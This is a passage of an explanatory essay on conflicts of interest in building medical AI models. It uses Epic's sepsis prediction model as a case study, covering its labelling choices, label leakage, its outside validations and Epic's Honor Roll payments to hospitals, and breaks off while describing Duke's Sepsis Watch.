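# Conflicts of interest in healthcare AI: industry-driven and clinician-led model building

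## How medical AI is built and where conflicts of interest enter

Medical AI models learn patterns from patient records, scans or medical text and use them to make predictions, interpret scans, draft documents or give advice. Some estimate the chance that a hospital patient will deteriorate overnight, while others mark suspicious areas on mammograms or turn recordings of consultations into clinical notes. Companies build many of these models, hospitals and universities build others, and some are built by companies working with hospitals or universities. Conflicts of interest arise because those who build, fund or buy a model may also gain from results that don't help patients.

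US hospitals get their AI models from several sources. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive AI, which estimates a risk or a future event, and 77% used generative AI, which mostly writes text. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their electronic health record (EHR) company, whose software stores patient records and is the system through which many models run. Another company supplied models to 68%, and 55% had developed some themselves. Among hospitals with generative AI, 61% had models from their EHR company, 85% had models from another company, and 29% had developed some themselves. The 29% may overstate how much hospitals build, because Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial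 model, for instance by writing instructions for it.

Whether a model is industry-driven or clinician-led depends more on who makes the decisions than on who writes the code. A model is industry-driven when a company that sells it or profits from its use decides its purpose, data, target and release. It is clinician-led when practising clinicians or their hospital decide its purpose, target and use, even if they hire a software firm to program it. A vendor is a company that sells or licenses a model to hospitals, insurers or clinicians.

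### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary interest, such as patients' welfare. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, their guidance on reporting randomised trials, and stress that a conflict implies risk but does not imply wrongdoing. A radiologist who owns shares in a scan-reading company has a conflict from the day she joins the committee that chooses scan-reading software, even if she votes for a competitor's product.

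Financial conflicts include salaries, grants, shares, consulting and speaking fees, and patents. Non-financial ones include academic commitments, personal relationships and political affiliations. A clinician who has spent five years on a model, and whose promotion depends on the papers, has a reason to find that it works even if no company is involved. Hopewell and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 trials in which 57% had at least one author who declared a financial conflict and only 4% had one who declared a non-financial conflict. The 4% figure is a poor guide to how common non-financial conflicts are, because there is no public database to check them against. There is also disagreement about how to distinguish a non-financial conflict from a reasonable point of view.

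Institutions have conflicts of interest too. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes two ways they arise. The institution may hold patents or shares whose value depends on its own research, or a senior official may hold shares in a company whose products the hospital is considering. These conflicts are harder to police than personal ones. A dean who reviews a professor's outside income gains nothing from it, but the executives who would review a hospital's stake in a company often depend on the hospital's finances for their own standing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system venture capital deals, by year*, the venture arms of ten leading academic medical centres have joined at least 453 investment deals since 2010, worth $12.1 billion, of which $1.1 billion went to health IT.

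### From the choice of problem to the bill

Before anyone collects data for a medical AI model, someone has to choose which problem to work on. A model for delirium, an acute confusion that some patients develop in hospital, may bring its buyer no new revenue, while a model that finds missed billing codes can pay for itself. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that the lack of suitable ways to pay for health AI has pushed the field toward tools with financial rather than clinical benefits. One of the two lead authors works at a venture capital firm, so this is partly an insider's view. The hospital survey loosely fits this account, with 53% of hospitals using predictive AI to simplify billing and 41% using it to recommend treatments. Academic builders face a similar conflict, since a topic with a ready-made dataset yields a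 paper sooner than a topic that patients care about more.

The builders then need records, and the cheapest ones come from whichever hospital will share them, whether or not its patients resemble those the model will be used on. American hospitals are allowed to sell properly de-identified data without asking patients. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, Metnick and Rozier-Byrd, lawyers whose firm has clients in the field, describe a large and lucrative market for this data. A hospital that sells its records may prefer the buyer who pays most to the one whose model would help most.

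The next step is to choose the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For delirium, the label could be a diagnosis code, which costs nothing extra to collect but captures only the cases that somebody noticed and coded. It could also be a daily bedside assessment, which takes staff time. This creates a financial incentive to use the code. Ordinary trials face the same kind of incentive. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of diabetes trials in which only 18% had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as stroke, amputation or quality of life. The rest used substitute outcomes that are quicker to measure.

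A trained model gives each patient a score, and someone must set the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Suppose the delirium model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop delirium. With a low threshold, it flags 200 patients, 40 of whom develop delirium. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 40 out of 200, or 20%, so nurses answer four false alarms for every true one. A higher threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but the model then misses more patients with delirium.

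| Setting | Patients with delirium | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 50 | 200 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.88 |
| High threshold | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Low threshold, second hospital | 10 | 175 | 8 | 80% | 5% | 0.88 |

The last column shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it stays at 0.88 whatever the threshold. It is also 0.88 in the table's second hospital, where the model ranks patients equally well but only 10 in 1,000 develop delirium and about 19 of every 20 alerts are false.

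A vendor that wants to advertise high sensitivity has a reason to set the threshold low, while a hospital short of nurses has a reason to set it high. Neither reason concerns the harm a missed case does to the patient. Jain and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of an insurance algorithm that could be adjusted to increase denials of care, with a promised saving of $3 for every $1 spent on it.

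External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that its builders did not use, whoever runs the test. Independent evaluation means testing by people with no financial tie to the developer. A vendor that tests its delirium model in a new hospital has validated it externally but not independently, and so has a university that holds the patent on its model and tests it on next year's patients. Money can influence whether a developer runs a demanding test at all. Jain and colleagues report that makers of most AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had evaluated them only on past records, often without stating the number of sites or patients. Hospital and university work has similar gaps. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a September 2026 review of 29 studies, found that researchers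 had developed most of the models on past records and had tested only a minority on new patients or in the daily work of a ward.

Once the results are in, the authors choose which number goes in the abstract. "AUROC 0.88" and "four out of five alerts are false" both describe the toy model accurately, but a sponsor will prefer the first. The delirium review found that studies commonly summarised performance with AUROC and reported other measures less consistently. This stage deserves scrutiny because, in drug research, company-sponsored studies reach conclusions that favour the product more often than other studies do.

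The people a hospital trusts to judge a model before buying it may have ties to its maker. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices to a federal database of company payments. Makers paid 46,315 US clinicians $59.3 million between 2017 and 2023, and the annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million. The average was about $1,280 per clinician over the seven years, and nearly all recipients had accepted food or drink. Payments went to 75% of heart-rhythm specialists but to under 10% of clinicians in most fields. Earlier research on implants found that doctors are more likely to use devices from companies that pay them, though companies may also choose to pay doctors who already like the product. Some physicians have larger financial stakes. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial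 Intelligence in Clinical Workflows*, a December 2025 article, warns that physicians who helped develop a tool may favour it because they hold shares or royalties.

Hospital managers feel a different pressure at this stage because they don't want to fall behind. *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that chief medical and nursing officers at major health systems see investment outpacing strategic discipline.

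Payment for use is the last stage, and it can distort all the earlier ones. Under usage-based pricing, the vendor earns more each time someone runs the model. If insurers reimburse each run, as they do for AI screening of diabetic eye disease, the hospital also earns more, and Jain and colleagues see a risk of unnecessary screening. Under performance-based pricing, the vendor takes a share of the money the model saves or brings in. If the model is medical coding software, the vendor and the customer both gain when it makes patients look sicker on paper than they are, which is called upcoding. Only the insurer or the taxpayer then has a reason to object.

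### Between the company and the clinic

Medical AI development ranges from industry-driven to clinician-led, and hospitals have been moving toward the middle of that range. The oldest arrangement is licensing, in which a company sells something a hospital's staff invented and pays the hospital a fee. The inventors often receive a share. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, their share was 35% of annual licence fees after expenses, according to an article by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, that drew on a 2017 survey.

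In a spin-off, the hospital helps to found a company around the invention and usually keeps shares. The Center for Connected Medicine's *A New Player In Biotech Investing* (2025) describes academic centres that no longer just license drug discoveries but also found companies and give them early venture finance; its publisher is itself such an investor. Becker's Hospital Review reports that health systems are increasingly turning their own technologies into standalone companies, partly for the revenue. Shares create a sharper conflict than licence fees because a share price can rise on a promising publication before any patient has benefited, while a fee arrives when somebody uses the product.

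In joint ventures and co-development deals, the hospital and the company both shape the product from the start. In *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI*, Athni describes the usual exchange, in which the hospital contributes de-identified records, clinical expertise and a place to test, and the company contributes models, computing and engineers. At Duke Health, heart specialists develop and test tools directly with the company Trase Systems. Mass General Brigham has a ten-year agreement with GE HealthCare on AI for scanners and radiology workstations. Mayo Clinic and Microsoft are developing a large healthcare model on Mayo's de-identified data. Mayo will validate the model in practice, and Microsoft will then distribute it to other health systems.

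Athni expects such partnerships to produce tools that fit clinical work better and to make it easier to test a model on new patients as it is developed. He also says that intellectual property, revenue sharing and conflicts of interest will need policies. The Mayo arrangement shows why these policies are needed. If a hospital in that position shares in sales, it supplies the data, judges the product and profits from a favourable judgment, so its validation cannot count as independent, however carefully its clinicians work. A model that clinicians designed for their own wards also becomes industry-driven, even if its code stays the same, once a company takes over decisions about its target and release.

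### The patient/industry trade-off

Khan and colleagues, four of them at Queen's University in Canada and one at a health-software company, give the fullest statement of the worry about industry. They argue that companies answer to shareholders, who expect profit and reputation to come before patient benefit when they conflict. Researchers still need company money, because advanced AI is expensive and public grants are scarce. Funders who want a quick return favour short studies, and short studies tend to use surrogate outcomes and computer-science measures rather than long-term patient outcomes. One such measure, the AUROC, summarises a model's performance across all patients but doesn't show what any one of them gains or loses. The result is a gap between a model's accuracy on paper and its value in the clinic, which two physicians, Pearse Keane and Eric Topol, named the "AI chasm" in 2018.

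Khan and colleagues support a role for industry because getting a model into clinics usually takes a company, and they write that a study benefiting only one party will not get its model that far. To protect patients' interests, they first recommend measuring outcomes for the individual, such as survival and quality of life. They want randomised trials where a model's error could deny someone care, for instance when it selects which scans a radiologist should look at. They also want predictions checked regularly against what later happens to patients. Patients and physicians, in their view, should take part before, during and after development, for example through a standing advisory group of people who live with the disease.

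For industry, they recommend models that can explain their outputs, partners with a reputation for putting patients first, openness about funding, and products such as smart scheduling, which help the health system as a whole and raise fewer legal and ethical complications. They add that open-source code would let outsiders look for hidden harms, but concede that code is hard to review and that trials would still be necessary.

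The paper is an argument and offers no new data on how often the two interests diverge in AI. Its best remedy is to tie a company's contract and publications to patients' outcomes, so that the company can profit only by improving them, whatever its motives. Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because a hospital can tell a good vendor from a well-advertised one only if somebody has tested the products openly, which often doesn't happen. Explanations are also a limited safeguard, because they may lead a clinician to trust a model that is wrong. The trade-off isn't confined to companies. A hospital that wants shorter stays, or a professor who wants a publication, can also settle for a convenient label and a flattering AUROC.

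### The case for industry

Industry has most of the money. Khan and colleagues' figures for Canada show that companies put C$26.4 billion into natural-science and engineering research in 2024, of which C$25.1 billion stayed within industry. Universities received C$5.79 billion from governments and C$1.2 billion from companies. Pennic (2026) reported in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab* that Ortet, a new laboratory for health AI, had a $500 million commitment behind it, which few hospitals could match. Producing good evidence is also expensive. Hopewell and colleagues put the median cost of a late-stage drug-company trial at $21.4 million and the average cost of a trial with UK public funding at about £1.3 million. An AI trial may cost less than either, but it still needs a funder, and Khan and colleagues grant that industry funders will often back riskier proposals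 than public funders will.

A model also needs maintenance after launch. Hospitals change their record systems, treatments change, and the junior doctor who wrote the code leaves. A vendor with a service contract has staff to maintain the model and could lose the customer if it doesn't. "We're not a software company or a technology company," one hospital executive said in a HealthLeaders article on whether to build or buy.

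Companies also have legal duties. In the United States, a company must obtain FDA authorisation before it sells a model that counts as a medical device, and the FDA can hold it to account afterwards. This gives patients limited protection, because most AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show substantial equivalence to an earlier device. Bergman and colleagues note that the earlier device often contained no AI. Still, when a vendor is involved, injured patients and their doctors have another party to hold responsible. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association now assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

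The strongest argument for industry-built models is that a vendor can supply them to hundreds of hospitals that have no data scientists, whereas a model that one teaching hospital builds for its own wards helps only that hospital's patients. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in multi-hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models, after allowing for size, finances and other differences. Larger hospitals and those with high operating margins were also more likely to build their own. A small independent hospital must usually choose between a vendor's model and none. MedTech Dive reported from a study of 2023 data that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to check them locally for accuracy and bias, so a small hospital that uses a vendor's model depends heavily on the vendor's own testing.

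## Epic's sepsis model and the outside tests of it

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals depend on a vendor's own testing. Epic Systems sells EHR software that serves 54% of US patients, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model runs inside that software and estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis. It is industry-driven because Epic decided its purpose, data, label and release, although *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), a statement by a doctor and a nurse on Epic's staff, stresses the company's work with hospitals.

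Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are vague and common to many other illnesses. Hospitals also have an incentive to use sepsis alerts, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis care. An alert that leads staff to treat more people early may improve a hospital's rating even if some of those people didn't need antibiotics.

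### How the first version worked

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as heart rate, and each b is a weight that the computer learns from past records. The penalty discourages large weights during training, so the model relies less on chance patterns in those records. Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the model had 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. The software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each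 hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

Two of Epic's choices could make the model look better than it was. The first was how it labelled patients as septic. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who studied the model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Epic set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing codes, like the diagnosis codes for delirium, leave out patients whose condition nobody recognised.

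Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and staff recognise and bill for 80 of them. A model that flags 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20 has a sensitivity of 75% when measured against billing records, but its true sensitivity is 60%. The 20 unrecognised patients are the ones who most needed a warning. Billing labels would count any alerts for them as false alarms, so training on those labels makes the model less likely to flag such patients.

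The other choice was to use antibiotic orders as an input. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis and order antibiotics at ten o'clock, the score might rise at a quarter past, and the patient might meet the formal criteria for sepsis at one. A test that compares the score with those criteria would count this as almost three hours' warning, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

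Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model's measured accuracy depended on when its scores were produced. They used the first version's scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, about the same as guessing. Sensitivity across the same three sets of scores fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20%.

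Leakage probably explains only part of the last drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 over the same step, and the extra loss suggests that it relied on decisions doctors had already made.

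### The 2021 test and Epic's reply

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the first version in June 2021, about three years after it went on the market. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and defined sepsis by criteria close to those federal agencies use. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet for customers. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and would have raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations.

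Out of every 1,000 hospitalisations in that test, about 66 involved sepsis. The model would have raised an alert in 181, of which 22 involved sepsis. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The other 44 patients with sepsis would have had no alert. Many of the 22 were already receiving treatment. Only about 5 were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so there were roughly 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped.

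Epic disputed the test's definition of sepsis. It told Contagion, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), that the Michigan approach "casts a wide net", counting more patients as possibly septic and so producing more false positives. But if the alerts stay the same, a broader definition generally reduces false positives, because some false alarms become correct, and it can increase the number of missed cases.

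Epic was still right that the definition of sepsis affects the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's later version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That spread of 0.09 is smaller than the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but the comparison is rough because it involves different versions of the model. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and who has it.

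According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also objected that Michigan had set the threshold low, which produces more false alarms. But Kamran and colleagues point out that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

Epic's better argument, made to Tech Brew (2021), was that the test lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before they switch a model on. Epic gave customers software for checking the model on their own patients and let them see how it had developed the model. A hospital that used the software could have discovered a poor fit before any nurse received an alert. But this leaves much of the testing to the buyer.

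Epic also pointed to the 183 patients in the Michigan data whom the model flagged and who hadn't received timely antibiotics. An earlier alert might have saved the lives of some of them. Whether 183 such cases justify alerts in nearly 7,000 hospitalisations depends on what else the staff would have done with the time, which the study didn't measure.

Researchers who test a famous product have interests too, since a striking failure is easier to publish than a dull success. The Michigan group's record is somewhat reassuring. Singh and colleagues had also tested Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting sicker, and found that it worked as well as the company claimed. Both Singh and Wong later worked on a test of the sepsis model's second version, which had much more favorable results.

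### Epic's grants to hospitals

In July 2021 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to the Becker's article *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The money came through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic started in 2017. Hospitals could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if they began using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades.

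Epic replied that it didn't charge for the sepsis model and that the Honor Roll was voluntary. The programme required a sepsis prediction model, but a hospital could use another vendor's or its own. That is a substantial defence, because the grant didn't depend on choosing Epic's product. But a hospital that already ran Epic's software and had no model would have found Epic's free one the easiest way to qualify. Glenn Cohen, who directs a health law centre at Harvard, objected that Epic advertised how many hospitals had adopted its algorithms while paying them to do so. He also criticised Epic for not publishing its award criteria.

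More is now public about the programme. FMOL Health (2026), a Catholic hospital group in Louisiana, lists eight components:

- ease of use for providers
- data and analytics
- financial performance
- exchange of health information
- stable infrastructure
- patient experience
- population health
- keeping up with Epic's latest features

The list doesn't mention a sepsis model, so the 2021 requirement may no longer apply. FMOL Health met all eight components and received $755,000. Temple Health in Philadelphia received $418,000 at the lowest of the three award levels, which requires five or six components, according to Becker's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026). The 2025 grants included $748,000 for New York City's public hospitals and $185,000 for SUNY Upstate Medical University, according to Becker's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (2025).

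Some of the eight components plainly help patients, since a hospital whose software is stable and shares records well is probably safer. The conflict is that the seller pays the hospital to adopt features that the hospital should be judging on their merits. A grant of $755,000 is small for a group with nine main hospitals, but it may matter more to the department that wins it. Singh raised a broader concern in 2021, arguing that Epic's own models needed closer scrutiny because Epic also controls the software through which other companies' models reach its customers.

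### The second version

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. EHRIntelligence attributes the change to critical evaluations of the first version. STAT covered the change that October under a headline that mentioned faulty alarms (cited in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency Case Study 1*, 2025). The new version uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below a certain level. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their results. Unlike a logistic regression, such a model can learn to treat a fast pulse differently in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery.

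Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, a definition that specialists published in 2016. A patient meets it when tests show new organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Records can't show suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics together with a culture of blood or another body fluid. Like the billing label, this method misses patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated.

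Hospitals can now train the new version of Epic's model on their own records. Dutta and colleagues explain that at Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and its training settings. The hospital's team matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. Although the hospital supplies the data and does much of the work, the new version remains industry-driven because Epic still decides what it predicts and which inputs it uses.

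The largest outside test came in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained the model locally before using it. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold at each one where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows their results per 1,000 encounters, with the number of flagged encounters rounded to the nearest five.

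| Health system | Sepsis per 1,000 | Flagged | Correctly flagged | PPV | AUROC | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 190 | 25 | 13% | 0.82 | 7.3 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.85 | 10.3 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 85 | 21 | 25% | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 55 | 11 | 20% | 0.92 | 4.2 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Epic told Becker's, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that hospitals using the update were seeing fewer false positives, and this comparison supports the claim. The new version's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 also agrees well with Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86, but is somewhat below the published figures for COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, three models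 developed at universities and hospitals.

Epic's own figures are still hard for the public to check. Wong and colleagues learned of an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from two Epic employees in a video meeting, while Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88 from the company's internal validation. That validation also gave a PPV of 14% to 20% when the model caught 60% of cases. A customer who knew to look past the AUROC could therefore get a fair idea from Epic's figures of how many alerts would be false.

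MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland and one of the four sites, is in the top tier of Epic's 2026 Honor Roll and states that it has made the list seven times. The other three systems aren't on the 2026 list. MetroHealth's place there is a financial tie between a hospital and a vendor whose product its staff helped to test, but it isn't evidence that the tie affected the results. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, and Wong and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve the tie. The model worked best at the two systems where sepsis was rarer and more often began before or soon after arrival, and Emory, which isn't on the Honor Roll, was close behind. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research on the first version at nine hospitals, which had also linked its accuracy to the kind of patients a hospital treats.

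The 60% sensitivity figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as missed cases lowers the model's sensitivity to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

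The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used the order for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. Using the first lactate test as the cutoff reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the result depends partly on which order is used to mark when doctors first suspected sepsis.

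Sepsis-3 may also not mark a useful moment to predict. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians reading a tidy summary may spot sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But if the survey is roughly right, a warning with Emory's median warning time of 1.9 hours would often come after a careful doctor had begun treatment.

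### One result per stay or one per score

Epic's model scores a patient every 15 minutes, so a four-day hospital stay produces 384 scores. Researchers can test whether the model ranked the patient correctly over the whole stay, or test each score separately. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version both ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for individual scores.

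The test per hospitalisation used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed sepsis, the highest score of the entire stay. Suppose the model raises a false alert on a patient's first day and another alert on the fourth day, two hours before sepsis begins. The test records one success and discards the false alert, which raises the AUROC. The AUROC also rises because patients without sepsis tend to have shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model has less time to raise a false alert about them.

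For the test per prediction, Tuttle and colleagues went through each stay hour by hour. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses have to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end. At the threshold Epic recommended for initial testing, the PPV was 14.5% per hospitalisation (six false alerts for every true one) and 4% per prediction (24 false alerts).

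Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced later, correct ones closer to the start of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that muting substantially reduced the number of alerts and recommend it for that purpose, but they didn't test its effect on the AUROC.

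The 0.62 at Tufts is lower than other researchers have found. Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 per prediction for sepsis within eight. The hospitals in those studies had trained the model on their own patients, while Tufts used the version that Epic supplies without local training. The difference may also be partly due to method, because Tufts calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. This prevents a model from scoring higher just because most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

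In all the studies, most alerts were false, and the share of false alerts was much higher when counted per prediction than per encounter. In the four-system test, the PPV was 13% to 26% per encounter but only 2% to 4% per prediction for sepsis within four hours. A vendor could advertise an AUROC of 0.86 for this model and a critic could quote 0.62, both accurately. A hospital deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list can reasonably use the per-encounter result, but one that plans to interrupt nurses with alerts needs the per-prediction result.

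### What outside testing changed

After the first version was criticised, Epic replaced the label and the type of model and let hospitals train it locally. The new version is more accurate on the same patients. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. For both versions, more than three years passed between release and outside testing (the Michigan study for the first, the four-system test for the new one), and hospitals were using the model to help treat patients all that time.

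None of the 2026 studies measured whether patients did better. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham, the model ran silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. Clinicians received alerts at the four health systems in the largest study, but Wong and colleagues didn't design that study to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

The evidence on outcomes comes mainly from the first version, and it is mixed. Epic told Becker's that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale after those hospitals began using the model. Dutta and colleagues describe one published before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. The study identified patients by billing codes, so better detection alone could have produced some of the improvement. For example, if 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die, the death rate is 20%. If an alert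 then leads staff to find and code 50 milder cases that patients would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 13% even though the number of deaths is the same.

A randomised study at MetroHealth avoided that problem by assigning emergency patients to usual care or to care in which staff also saw the model's warning. Barey told Siwicki that patients in the second group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays. Pharmacists and doctors responded to the warnings together, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. The hospital also ended the trial early because the results were good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the first version that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A trial of the second version could assign some wards or hospitals to use the alerts and others to go without,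 then compare deaths, unnecessary antibiotics and the hours that staff spend on false alarms.

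## Sepsis models built by hospitals and universities

Several teaching hospitals have built their own sepsis models, and three of the best known are Sepsis Watch at Duke Health in North Carolina, TREWS at Johns Hopkins in Maryland and COMPOSER at the University of California San Diego. Clinicians had far more influence over these models than Epic's customers had over the first version of its sepsis model. But the builders had interests too. Duke wanted a better score on a federal quality measure, and each team has ties to a start-up.

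### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In October 2015, a group of frontline clinicians at Duke proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier. Previous alerts had worn staff out without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work from then until the launch in Duke University Hospital's emergency department in November 2018.

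Clinicians from several specialties defined sepsis for Duke's model, including the time window and cut-off for each measurement. In Duke's own validation study, *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, a patient counted as having sepsis if the record showed at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, an order for a blood culture and at least one failing organ. The clinicians aligned their criteria with SEP-1, the federal measure of whether hospitals give sepsis patients the recommended tests and treatments on time.

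This choice had a medical reason, since SEP-1 sets deadlines at three and six hours and an early warning helps staff meet them. It also suited the hospital, because Duke's SEP-1 results were poor and about to become public. In the months before launch, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours.

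Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network that reads a patient's measurements in sequence and updates its estimate every hour. Its inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, so its score can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion, as the first version of Epic's model did. Duke's team included these inputs because they improved performance. The label also requires a blood culture order, so the inputs may overlap heavily with it. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model using only scores from before the first order. The same test would show how much of Sepsis Watch's accuracy remains without such clues.

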